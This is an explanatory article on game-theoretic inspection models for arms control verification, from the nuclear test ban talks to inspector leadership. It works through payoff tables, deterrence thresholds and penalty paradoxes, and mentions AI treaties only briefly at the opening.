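# Game-theoretic models of arms control verification and what they imply for AI treaties

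## What is an inspection game, and what is the inspector's dilemma?

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows a rule that it may want to break. The rule can be a clause of an arms control treaty, a tax law or the duty to buy a train ticket. The inspector can rarely check everything, and an inspectee that cheats will do so where and when it expects nobody to look. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what the other will do, which is the kind of problem that game theory studies. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s, which was followed by applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Proposals to limit AI chips, large training runs or the pace of AI development raise the question that the first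 models addressed, which is how one side can make sure that a rival keeps its promise when it can look only some of the time.

### A test ban with a few visits a year

The original case was the nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, including those underground. A deep underground test releases no radioactive debris, so outsiders can detect it only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and agreed on a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, plus ten ships. William Penney, the British delegate who had proposed the network, believed it would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. Estimates of that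 remainder ranged from 20 events a year (the Soviet figure) to 100 (the American one), according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* also gave 100 as a possible number of demands for inspection. All of these estimates rested on little evidence, since the experts had seismic records of only one underground nuclear explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957.

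According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the American draft test ban treaty of April 1961 asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, depending on how many seismic events remained unidentified, and the Soviet Union would accept three. By early 1963, President Kennedy had lowered his request to seven, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. Some participants thought five was the logical compromise, but apparently neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer, saying the West would use the visits for espionage, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of that summer did not ban underground tests.

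The two sides also disagreed about how to set the number of visits. The Americans insisted that it depend on the number of suspicious events. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records Fedorenko, a Soviet diplomat, objecting to this link; Moscow had long wanted a fixed number, settled politically. The number of events does matter, because it determines what proportion of them a fixed number of visits can reach. Three visits a year would reach 3 per cent of 100 unidentified events, but 15 per cent of 20. An inspection game is a way to work out whether a chance of that size would deter a government from cheating, given what it would gain from a secret test and lose if caught.

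### The four outcomes

Consider a simplified treaty that covers one country for one month. The inspectee either complies or hides a small test among the month's earthquakes, and the inspector either uses a visit or saves it. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. For simplicity, we also assume that a visit finds any violation. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
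|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | The ban holds, and the visit was wasted | The violation comes to light, and the inspectee pays a penalty |
| **Inspector does not visit** | The ban holds, at no expense | The violation succeeds, and the inspectee keeps its gain |

A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome. Modellers usually set the payoff for compliance at zero, so the inspectee's payoff is positive for an undetected violation and negative for a detected one. The inspector prefers compliance without a visit, followed closely by compliance with an unnecessary visit. A detected violation is much worse for the inspector than either, and an undetected violation is the worst outcome.

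No pair of choices in the table is stable, because one player would always gain by switching. If the inspector is certain to visit, the inspectee does best to comply. But an inspector who is sure of compliance would rather not visit. If the inspectee can count on no visit, it does better to test, and an inspector who expects a test does better to visit, which restarts the cycle. Von Stengel (2014) describes these preferences as circular in *Recursive Inspection Games*.

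The inspector's dilemma is the problem that an inspection is wasted on a party that complies, yet a party that expects no inspection has reason to violate. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates it with the Munich transport system, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. With a single inspector on the whole network, many passengers would ride free and that inspector would collect plenty of fines. If inspectors checked every passenger, everybody would pay the fare and the inspectors would collect nothing. Fines are therefore a poor measure of whether the checks work. An arms inspectorate that never finds anything is even harder to evaluate, because successful deterrence and successful concealment would both produce a clean record.

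The dilemma arises only if the inspector has some reason to avoid inspecting a party that complies. In the Munich example, that reason is the inspector's wage. Avenhaus also describes a simple arms control model in which inspections cost nothing and never raise a false alarm, meaning a finding of violation against a party that complied. In that model, the inspector loses nothing by always checking, and compliance is stable if the chance of missing a violation is low enough, given the gain from violating and the penalty for being caught. The dilemma returns if false alarms can happen and harm both sides. A small quota has a similar effect even if the visits are free, because a visit used this month is not available next month. A test ban with three visits a year therefore had the same dilemma.

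An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. In the month-long game above, the only equilibrium is one in which both players use mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, such as inspecting one month in five. Randomness helps the inspector because the inspectee can use any fixed timetable to work out when it is safe to cheat. If inspectors always went to the year's first three suspicious events, a government would only have to wait for the fourth. It is harder to imagine a government deciding at random whether to break a treaty, but its probability of cheating can also be read as the degree of doubt that the inspector ought to have.

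How much violation remains in equilibrium depends on the payoffs, and researchers changed how they modelled these early on. *Inspection and crime prevention (2013)* notes that many of the early inspection models were zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. This makes sense if we presume that the inspectee will violate and ask only how long the violation will stay hidden, because the inspector wants that time to be short and the inspectee wants it to be long. The zero-sum form is also convenient because the best strategies depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities, as the economist Akira Okada points out in the foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020). To ask whether a government would violate at all, the modeller must also include political quantities, namely how much the government wants the gain and fears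 the penalty.

The zero-sum form also misdescribes what the inspector wants. Washington would have preferred that the Soviet Union keep the ban than that it be caught testing. When a violation is caught, the inspectee is penalized and the inspector faces what von Stengel calls "the failure of the inspection regime". Both players would have preferred compliance, so the game is nonzero-sum. Von Stengel credits the idea to Maschler (1966), *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, in which one player has promised to perform a duty and the other may check occasionally that the promise is being kept.

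### What verification is for

Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, write that verification "is not an end in itself". Avenhaus gives it two purposes in an arms control treaty: to deter the state from violating the treaty and, if it does so anyway, to detect the violation as quickly and with as high a probability as possible. The risk of detection is itself a deterrent. Avenhaus and Krieger quote a 1972 document of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, as saying that safeguards deter "by the risk of early detection". Speed matters because a violation discovered after the bomb is finished may be beyond remedy.

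Neither definition covers reassurance, which a treaty also needs. Richards and Zavales write that in the 1950s Western governments feared the closed nature of Soviet society would allow the Soviets to test in secret and gain a lead in weapons. That kind of fear can wreck a treaty even when both sides comply. Inspections that find nothing reduce the fear if they had a fair chance of detecting a violation. A government that complies therefore has its own reason to want inspections, although false alarms increase the fear.

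Some officials and political scientists object to the whole approach because game theorists always assume that a state might cheat on an agreement it has just ratified. Avenhaus replies that the method requires this assumption, since showing that compliance is an equilibrium means showing that the state would get less by departing from it. This seems right, and it also means that if a state would not gain by cheating, its treaty partner can rely on compliance without having to judge the other government's sincerity. But the conclusion depends on the modeller using the right payoffs, and estimating these for a foreign government is largely guesswork.

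Avenhaus and Krieger exclude two similar kinds of problem from inspection games. They exclude quality control because faults occur by accident, with no opponent planning them to escape the sample. They also exclude pure search, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine in war, because the submarine breaks no agreement by hiding.

Inspectors also need to know where to go. Declared sites are places that the inspectee has reported under the treaty, and inspectors visit them to check that the report is true. Undeclared sites are places it has hidden, so someone has to find them before inspectors can visit. Under a test ban, this was the main job of the seismic network, which would locate secret explosions within a very large country so that a team could visit the site. According to the National Academies, American scientists soon calculated that testing in a huge underground cavity could weaken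 the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more, and suggested that a violator might fire its test during a large earthquake. Either method could keep the explosion off the list of suspicious events, and a larger quota of visits would then not help. If the network misses half of all secret tests, inspectors who visit every event on the list will still catch at most half.

In this case, the seismic network turned out to be the smaller problem. Richards and Zavales conclude from more than 1,500 later underground tests that seismic monitoring was far better than the negotiators had believed. They also conclude that it had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s, but by then the chance of a comprehensive ban had passed.

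### Three phases of research

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the history of these models into three phases, each following the treaties of its time.

The first phase of research ran from about 1961 to 1968 and concentrated on the test ban. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the American military, produced others. One RAND memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher 1962), considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events in a given period, such as seismic events under a test ban. It also allows for an inspectee that tampers with the pool from which the inspector draws the sample. Researchers in this phase were strong on game theory but gave less attention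 to measurement error.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 changed what modellers studied. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the IAEA had to check that nobody was diverting uranium or plutonium from civil plants. It relied on material accountancy, which compares the amount of nuclear material that should be in a plant with the amount inspectors measure. These measurements are inexact, so a small shortfall may be due to diversion or measurement error. From 1968 to about 1985, modellers therefore combined game theory with statistical decision theory.

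The third phase began around 1985, with treaties that gave inspectors much more access. In 1963, Moscow had withdrawn its offer of three visits a year. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 brought on-site inspections and continuous monitoring of factory gates into US-Soviet arms control, according to the official history of the On-Site Inspection Agency (2019), the American body responsible for carrying them out. Treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons followed. Over the same years, the Non-Proliferation Treaty appeared to fail in Iraq and North Korea, and much of Iraq's secret work had gone on outside the places that inspectors routinely visited. Avenhaus and colleagues write that modellers in this phase turned to the point where the technical and political sides of verification meet.

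Their survey stops in 1996, but game theorists kept publishing models of inspections. By 2020, Avenhaus and Krieger thought there were so many models, built on such similar assumptions, that even specialists struggled to keep track of them. Modellers had often documented those assumptions poorly, which made it very difficult for practitioners to tell whether a given model described their own inspections.

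## Why does it matter that the game is not zero-sum?

The month-long test ban game has no stable pair of choices, so each side has to act at random. To find the probabilities, we need payoffs for the four outcomes. Each cell below lists the inspector's payoff first and the inspectee's second.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −5, 0 | −40, −80 |
| **Inspector does not visit** | 0, 0 | −100, 20 |

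The numbers are invented, not estimates of what a secret test was worth to Moscow. The inspector loses 5 for a wasted visit, 100 for an undetected test and 40 for a detected one, so detection reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. The inspectee gains 20 if its test goes undetected and loses 80 if the inspector finds it. Each player's payoffs measure only its own preferences, so there is no need to decide whether a loss of 5 would hurt Washington as much as it would hurt Moscow.

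### Solving the game

Suppose the inspector visits with probability p. The inspectee gets 0 if it complies. If it violates, it gets 20 with probability 1 − p and −80 with probability p, which averages out at

20(1 − p) − 80p = 20 − 100p.

This is positive when p is below 0.2 and negative when p is above 0.2. The inspectee is willing to choose at random only when p is exactly 0.2, because it then does equally well either way. In equilibrium, therefore, the inspector visits one month in five.

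The same reasoning gives the violation rate. If the inspectee violates with probability v, a visit gives the inspector an average of −5(1 − v) − 40v, or −5 − 35v. Staying at home gives it −100v. The two are equal when 65v = 5, so v is 1/13, or about 7.7 per cent. The inspector's average payoff is then −100/13, or about −7.7, and the inspectee's is 0. Over 65 months, the inspectee would on average commit five violations, and the inspector would catch one.

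This is a poor result for the inspector and no better than compliance for the inspectee. If the inspectee always complied and the inspector kept visiting one month in five, the inspector would lose only 1 a month and the inspectee would still get 0. But an inspector that was sure of compliance would stop visiting, unless it could bind itself to a rule in advance.

Each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs. The visit rate of 0.2 comes from the inspectee's 20 and 80, and the violation rate of 1/13 comes from the inspector's 5, 40 and 100. The next table shows some strange consequences of this by changing one feature of the example at a time.

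| Change to the example | Visit rate | Violation rate | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1/13 | −7.7 |
| Penalty doubled, from 80 to 160 | 0.11 (1/9) | 1/13 | −7.7 |
| Inspectee receives 10 for complying | 0.10 | 1/13 | −7.7 |
| A wasted visit costs 2 instead of 5 | 0.20 | 1/31 | −3.2 |

Doubling the penalty does not reduce violations. The inspector visits less often but misses a larger share of the violations (eight in nine, up from four in five), so its payoff stays the same. Paying the inspectee to comply has a similar effect. Cheaper visits do reduce violations, even though the inspector visits no more often than before. An inspector that loses little by a wasted visit will visit on slight suspicion, so the inspectee has to keep violations rare or the inspector would prefer to visit every time.

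### The deterrence threshold

So far, a visit has always found a violation. Real inspectors miss things, so let d be the detection probability, meaning the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there to be found. Let g be the inspectee's gain from an undetected violation and f the penalty for a detected one, both measured against compliance. The overall chance of being caught is p × d. On average, a violation brings the inspectee

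g(1 − pd) − f × pd,

and this is zero or less whenever

p × d ≥ g/(g + f).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, the overall chance of being caught at which the inspectee no longer gains by violating. In the example it is 20/100, or 0.2. If a visit finds a test only half the time, the inspector has to visit with probability 0.4 to reach the threshold. If d is 0.2, it has to visit every month, and if d is lower, no inspection rate deters. With d at 0.1 and a visit every month, the inspectee still gains 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10 on average by violating.

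The formula also gives the penalty needed to deter cheating with a given number of visits. The test ban talks considered three visits a year. Assuming that every secret test shows up among the suspicious events and that a visit to the site always exposes it, three visits would deter a government on the American count of 100 events only if the penalty were at least 32 times the gain from cheating. On the Soviet count of 20, a penalty of six times the gain would be more than enough. A negotiator who thought three visits were enough was therefore also assuming, perhaps without realizing it, something about how badly Moscow would suffer if caught.

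Other models give similar results. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) summarizes earlier work by Haphuriwat and colleagues on a game in which the inspector can retaliate against a violator. Unless retaliation severely harmed the violator, the inspector would probably have to inspect everything. Partial inspection, which could deter violations in theory, might not do so in practice.

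The threshold also depends on two numbers that the inspector does not know. If the inspectee's gain is really 40 and the inspector believes it is 20, the true threshold is 1/3, and an inspector that visits one month in five will face a violation every month. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) extends a verification model to cover uncertainty about the other side's payoffs. One approach, which Weissenberger describes as ad hoc, was to maximize "excess deterrence" rather than settle for just enough. A margin seems sensible because visiting somewhat too often wastes only a few visits, while visiting somewhat too rarely changes the inspectee's best choice from compliance to certain violation.

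### What goes wrong if catching a violator counts as a win

In a zero-sum version of the game, the inspector's payoff is the negative of the inspectee's. The inspector would then score −20 for an undetected test, +80 for a detected one, and 0 for compliance, with or without a visit. A visit never leaves the inspector worse off, so its dilemma disappears. It can visit every month, and the inspectee will comply.

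Restoring the inspector's original payoffs of −5 for a wasted visit and −100 for an undetected test does not fix this if a detected test still counts as +80. The visit rate stays at 0.2 because the inspectee's payoffs have not changed, but the predicted violation rate falls from 1/13 to 1/37, and the inspector's average loss falls from 7.7 to 2.7. An inspector that gains from catching violations is willing to visit when a violation is less likely, so the inspectee has to violate less often to avoid prompting a visit. Anyone who used this version to decide whether to sign a treaty would underestimate both the violation rate and the average loss by a factor of nearly three.

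Later modellers have mostly followed Maschler in treating a caught violation as a loss for the inspector too. Von Stengel expresses each side's loss from a caught violation as a multiple of what that side gains or loses from a successful one. The inspector's multiple must lie between 0 and 1, so that the inspector prefers compliance to a caught violation and a caught violation to a missed one. The inspectee's multiple can be any number from 0 up. In the running example, the inspector's multiple is 0.4 (40 against 100) and the inspectee's is 4 (80 against 20).

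Von Stengel also proves that, in his multi-period game, each player's equilibrium strategy is its min-max strategy against the other's payoffs, the one that keeps the other player's best attainable payoff as low as possible. An analyst can therefore work out how often to inspect as if the inspector's only aim were to keep the inspectee's payoff down. The zero-sum inspection schedules of the 1960s are thus still usable, provided that the inspectee's payoffs in them are right.

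In the one-month example, this shortcut works for the inspector but not for the inspectee. A visit rate of 0.2 is the lowest that keeps the inspectee from gaining anything by cheating. But a government that wanted only to hurt the inspector would test every month, since even a detected test costs the inspector 40, while compliance can cost it no more than 5. The zero-sum method thus gives the right visit rate and a wildly wrong violation rate. (The result holds for both players in von Stengel's game because a wasted visit there leaves later periods unguarded, which can be worse for the inspector than catching a violation now.)

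After using zero-sum models for several chapters, Avenhaus and Canty ask in *Inspector Leadership* (2009) whether the zero-sum model is justified. They point out that both players want to avoid false alarms, even if the inspectee is certain to violate, so the players' interests are not wholly opposed.

Extra inspection capacity can hurt the inspector in a nonzero-sum game, which is impossible in a zero-sum one. Deutsch and colleagues found this effect for an inspector that divides a limited budget among several sites. As the budget grows, the inspector makes the most tempting sites less attractive to violate, until the next site becomes equally attractive. The inspectee then spreads its violations over one more site, each unit of inspection achieves less, and the inspector's payoff can drop. Deutsch and colleagues compare this to the Braess paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey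 slower. The drop occurs only at particular budget levels, so it is hardly a general argument for small inspectorates, but it does mean that modelers have to show that more inspection helps rather than assume it.

### Better technology, fewer inspections

*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) examines when an arms control agreement is desirable despite imperfect verification, and what can sustain it without third-party enforcement. The best known of the paper's several paradoxes is that the inspector will use a better verification technology less often.

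The running example has the same property. In equilibrium, the overall chance of being caught must equal the threshold of 0.2, so the visit rate is 0.2/d. As d rises, the inspector needs fewer visits to keep that chance at 0.2. The table below assumes that the inspector loses 100 from a missed violation, whether or not it visited.

| Detection probability (d) | Visit rate | Violation rate | Inspector's payoff | Inspectee's payoff |
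|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1/13 (8%) | −7.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1/7 (14%) | −14.3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1/4 (25%) | −25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 (100%) | −94 | 10 |

Better technology is still worth having. When d rises from 0.5 to 1, the inspector makes half as many visits and the violation rate also falls by almost half. The violation rate falls because each visit does more to limit the damage from a violation, which makes the inspector willing to visit on less suspicion. An outsider who judged the inspectorate by its number of visits would wrongly conclude that it had become less effective.

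The table can also be used to judge whether a treaty is worthwhile. Each government has to compare its payoff under the treaty with what it could expect without one. Suppose that, with no treaty, both sides would test openly and the inspector would lose 30. A treaty with d at 0.5 is then better for the inspector, at −14.3. Even with d just above 0.2, the treaty is slightly better, at about −29. Just below 0.2, the inspectee switches to certain violation and the inspector's payoff falls to about −88, much worse than with no treaty. In this example, then, verification does not have to be very good for the treaty to benefit the side that keeps it, but d does have to be above 0.2.

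When verification is adequate, the inspectee's payoff is 0, so it will sign only if it prefers mutual restraint to open testing by both sides. But if verification is too weak to deter cheating, the inspectee can expect to gain by signing the treaty and then violating it. A government's eagerness to sign a weakly verified treaty is therefore poor evidence that it intends to comply.

American officials wanted verification systems to give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* uses a simple model to argue that a more ambiguous system can be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. Inspectors have more reason to trust a suspicious finding from a good system. But a good system also deters violations, so a suspicious finding is more likely to have an innocent explanation than it would be if cheating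 were common. Because these effects work against each other, the inspector may be left quite unsure.

### Do harsher penalties reduce violations?

The result that doubling the penalty leaves the violation rate unchanged is best known from a dispute about crime. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, describes a game in which drivers choose whether to speed and police choose whether to enforce the limit. This is the inspection game under different names, and it has the same kind of solution. Tsebelis concludes that heavier fines lead police to enforce the limit less often but don't change how often drivers speed. He concludes the same about welfare policies that make an honest life more attractive. Tsebelis (1990) states the claim bluntly in its title, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

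Tsebelis was criticizing the economic theory of deterrence, in which a would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and size of punishment. He thinks this theory mistakenly treats the chance of being punished like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on what people do, even though the police respond to how drivers behave. He calls this error the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

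The running example shows the adjustment he has in mind. Suppose the penalty doubles to 160 while the inspector still visits one month in five. The inspectee's expected payoff from a violation is now 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 160 = −16, so at first it complies. But the inspector notices that its visits find nothing and makes fewer of them. Once the visit rate falls below 1/9, the expected payoff from a violation is positive again, and the inspectee goes back to violating.

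Tsebelis offers several arguments that this is more than a quirk of one small game:

- The result survives if each player is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs.
- It does not need highly rational players. Tsebelis argues that drivers and police who simply switch to whatever paid better last time will end up at the same equilibrium.
- It extends to games with many possible crimes, as long as no stable pair of fixed choices exists. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, returned to this case and to the case in which both sides have incomplete information, and again found that penalties change what the police do and leave crime as it was.

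The argument about simple-minded players is the least convincing. If everyone switches to whatever worked better last time, drivers and police can repeat the same cycle of choices forever. The argument also requires a long series of encounters from which both sides can learn. Police and drivers have that, but a government deciding whether to break a major treaty may face the choice only once, with no earlier violations from which to learn how the inspector behaves.

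Tsebelis cites indirect empirical evidence, a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences in which Daniel Nagin found the evidence insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime, let alone to measure the effect. Tsebelis takes this as support for the game-theoretic result, but the support is weak because studies can fail to find an effect that exists. Tsebelis himself mentions that legal systems tend to become stricter when crime rises, which could hide a deterrent effect. Heavier penalties would then appear alongside more crime even if they were holding it down.

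Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, disputes the assumption about the police. He accepts that the prison term written into a law may not deter anyone, since an offender is unlikely to serve it. He thinks offenders are deterred by the punishment they can actually expect. But a heavier penalty would be cancelled out only if the police undid the legislature's decision by relaxing their efforts. They could do this only if nobody supervised them, and Tullock says that they are supervised.

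The disagreement depends on whether the inspector can change its inspection rate. Suppose a treaty fixes the visit rate at 0.15. With a penalty of 80, the threshold is 0.2, so the inspectee violates every month. Doubling the penalty had no effect on violations when the inspector could adjust its rate, but here it lowers the threshold to 1/9, or about 0.11, so the fixed rate is enough to stop violations altogether.

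Both situations occur in arms control. Where a treaty sets a quota of inspection visits and the inspectors use all of them, Tullock's objection seems right, and a heavier penalty can deter. A government's own monitoring is closer to what Tsebelis describes, because a treaty doesn't oblige it to keep as many analysts or satellites on the task after years of clean reports. Its effort may well decline as confidence grows, and a harsher penalty could speed up the decline.

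Tsebelis extends his argument to economic sanctions, one of the penalties a treaty violator might face. If sanctions would hurt the target country less than it gains from its conduct, it will carry on, and there is no point in imposing them. If they would hurt it more, the inspection game applies, and making the sanctions heavier will not change how often the target misbehaves. He suggests this explains why scholars think sanctions fail while governments keep using them.

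Even on Tsebelis's account, a heavier penalty is useful because it reduces the need for monitoring. He notes that the head of an organization who can set rewards and punishments will want to increase both for this reason. The same would apply to a treaty whose members disagree about how many visits they can tolerate. In the running example, doubling the penalty cuts the visit rate from 0.2 to 0.11 with no increase in violations. Fewer visits might be a concession worth having for a government that regards foreign inspectors as spies, as Khrushchev did, if the other side could make the threat of a heavier penalty believable.

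## What does an inspector gain by announcing the inspection rule?

In the month-long test ban game, the inspector loses 7.7 on average because it cannot commit itself to keep visiting an inspectee that complies. To solve this, Maschler proposed in 1966 changing the order of moves so that the inspector can announce its mixed strategy in advance. The inspectee has already promised to comply, so it cannot respond by openly threatening to break its word.

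Game theorists call it inspector leadership when the inspector announces a random inspection rule and commits to it before the inspectee chooses whether to comply. The idea comes from economics. Heinrich von Stackelberg took a model in which two firms choose their output simultaneously and changed it so that one firm chooses first and the other sees that choice before making its own.

The inspector announces only the rule and must keep the randomly chosen dates and places secret until the inspectors arrive. If the inspector revealed at the start of each month whether it would visit, the inspectee would comply in the one month in five with a visit and test in the other four. The inspector would then lose 81 a month on average.

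### Announcing a rate of one month in five

Suppose the inspector binds itself to visit with probability p. The inspectee knows p but not whether a visit is coming this month. As before, the inspectee violates if p is below 0.2 and complies if it is above 0.2. The inspector's payoff is −100 + 60p if the inspectee violates and −5p if it complies.

| Announced visit rate | Inspectee's choice | Inspector's payoff |
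|---|---|---|
| 0 | Violates | −100 |
| 0.1 | Violates | −94 |
| 0.19 | Violates | −88.6 |
| 0.2 | Complies | −1 |
| 0.25 | Complies | −1.25 |
| 1 | Complies | −5 |

The best inspection rate to announce is 0.2, the same as the equilibrium rate without an announcement. Announcing it reduces the inspector's average loss from 7.7 to 1 because the inspectee stops violating. The inspectee's payoff is 0 in both cases.

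von Stengel proves this for any game with two choices a side and the same circular preferences, on one condition. At the equilibrium visit rate, the inspector must be better off if the inspectee complies. The example easily meets this condition, since at a rate of 0.2 the inspector gets −1 from compliance and −88 from a violation. Without an announcement, the inspectee violates one month in 13, and the inspector's −7.7 is the average of −1 and −88 in those proportions.

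Announcing the rule also makes heavier penalties useful to the inspector. When the inspector could not commit to a rule, doubling the penalty left its payoff at −7.7. With an announced rule, doubling the penalty lowers the inspection rate needed to deter violations to 1/9 and raises the inspector's payoff from −1 to about −0.56. The rule already deters all violations, so the whole gain comes from inspecting less often.

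Announcing the inspection rate prevents violations that an inspectee would commit if it underestimated the rate. An inspector might prefer secrecy out of concern that a cheat who knows the odds could exploit them, but secrecy helps only if the inspectee overestimates the rate, and the inspectee can correct that mistake by counting visits.

### Why an indifferent inspectee complies

At a rate of exactly 0.2, the inspectee gets 0 whether it complies or violates, so it has no incentive to comply. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose the response that was better for the inspector, here compliance. He added that the inspector did not need this assumption, because it could announce a slightly higher rate. At 0.201, the inspectee loses 0.1 on average by violating, and the inspector's loss rises only from 1 to 1.005.

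In 1991, Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir turned this into a proof, which von Stengel also uses. Suppose the inspectee sometimes violated when the announced rate was 0.2. The inspector would then want to announce a slightly higher rate, but whatever rate it chose, one closer to 0.2 would cost less and still deter violations. Because the inspector would have no best rate to announce, this cannot be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the inspectee complies at 0.2. A real inspector would want a margin anyway, and visiting one month in four instead of one in five costs only an extra 0.25 a month.

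### Why announcing is worthless in a zero-sum game

In the zero-sum version of the example, a visit rate of 0.2 again gives the inspectee an expected payoff of 0 whether it complies or violates. The inspector's payoff is the negative of the inspectee's, so it is also 0 on average either way, and the inspector gains nothing by inducing compliance. The same is true in any zero-sum game, because a rule that makes one player indifferent also makes the other indifferent. Announcing the rule is valuable in the original example because, at that visit rate, a violation hurts the inspector but doesn't benefit the inspectee on average.

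In *Inspector Leadership*, Avenhaus and Canty use announced strategies to justify results they reached earlier in their book by zero-sum methods. In the running example, the zero-sum visit rate of 0.2 is also the best rate to announce, which shows why this justification can work.

It also matters which side can commit. If the inspectee could bind itself to violate slightly less than one month in 13, the inspector would do best never to visit. The inspectee would then gain about 1.5 a month, and the inspector would still lose about 7.7. Maschler rules this out because a government that has promised to obey a treaty cannot openly announce a schedule for breaking it. This is reasonable for secret tests but less convincing for an open violation that the government cannot easily reverse, because the inspector then has to respond to something that has already happened.

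### When inspections can miss a violation

*Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) analyzes a game in which an inspection may miss a violation. If both sides choose their strategies at the same time, there are three possible equilibria, and the inspectee is not certain to comply in any of them. If the inspector instead announces its strategy first and credibly commits to it, it can deter violations with certainty, provided that the detection probability is above a threshold.

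The running example gives the same pattern. With detection probability d, the inspector has to announce a rate of 0.2/d.

| Detection probability (d) | Rate to announce | Inspector's payoff without commitment | Inspector's payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −7.7 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −14.3 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | −25 | −4 |
| 0.1 | No rate deters | −94 | −94 |

Commitment helps the inspector most when detection is mediocre. It saves the inspector 21 a month when d is 0.25, 6.7 when detection is perfect, and nothing when d is below 0.2.

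Kilgour and Brams argue that leadership generally benefits both sides. In the running example, the inspectee gets 0 with or without it, but may still benefit if leadership makes the inspector willing to sign the treaty. Suppose that d is 0.5 and that the inspector would lose 10 a month with no treaty. An inspector that cannot commit expects −14.3 under the treaty and should refuse it, while one that can commit expects −2 and should sign. An inspectee that prefers mutual restraint to open testing would then get a treaty that the inspector would otherwise have refused.

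### When the inspector does not know the inspectee's payoffs

The models so far assume that the inspector knows exactly which inspection rate would deter a violation. The 1991 paper *Inspector leadership with incomplete information*, by Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir, covers an inspector that does not know the inspectee's payoffs and so cannot be sure which rate is enough.

In the running example, suppose the inspectee's gain from an undetected test is probably 20 but might be 40, which would raise the threshold to 1/3. If the inspector announces a rate of 0.2, it loses 1 if the gain is 20 and 88 if it is 40. If it announces 1/3, it loses about 1.67 in both cases. The higher rate is better if the chance of the larger gain exceeds about 0.8 per cent. An inspector should therefore be willing to inspect considerably more often than its best estimate requires, in case it has misjudged the other government.

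But the insurance isn't always worthwhile. Suppose the inspectee might gain 2,000, perhaps because a secret test would give it a decisive weapon. To deter that government, the inspector would have to visit in 96 per cent of months, at a cost of about 4.8. This is worthwhile only if the chance of facing such a government is above about 4.4 per cent. Below that, the inspector does better to announce 0.2 and accept the risk. An announced rule therefore doesn't guarantee compliance if the inspector is unsure which kind of government it faces, and the violations that remain will come from the governments with the most to gain.

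### What would make the inspector keep its word?

All of these results assume that the inspector will carry out its announced rule, even though it could save an average of 1 a month by not inspecting once the inspectee complies. Von Stengel acknowledges that the result requires the power to commit. Announcing a higher rate than the minimum needed helps a little. With an announced rate of 0.2, the inspectee will violate if it expects the inspector to skip any visits, while a rate of 0.25 still deters violation if the inspector skips up to a fifth of them.

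*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) examines how much depends on this assumption. In the model, a principal dictates what an agent must do and can pay to inspect the agent, but cannot reward it with money or fine it. With full commitment, the principal inspects some types of agent at random, but with limited commitment, the principal's preferred equilibrium has it inspect each type either always or never. This isn't a treaty model, since the agent reports on itself and may refuse to take part, but it suggests that random inspection is the part of the plan that most needs commitment. In the running example, an inspector that cannot commit still inspects at random, but only because the inspectee sometimes violates.

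Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, say that various international safeguards systems use the leadership principle, in which the inspector announces its procedure first. In their model, the inspector announces a statistical test that specifies which readings will trigger an alarm. The inspectee then decides whether to comply, and neither side can change its choice later. In the simplest case, the inspector does best to set the test so that the inspectee is just indifferent between complying and violating, as with the visit rate of 0.2.

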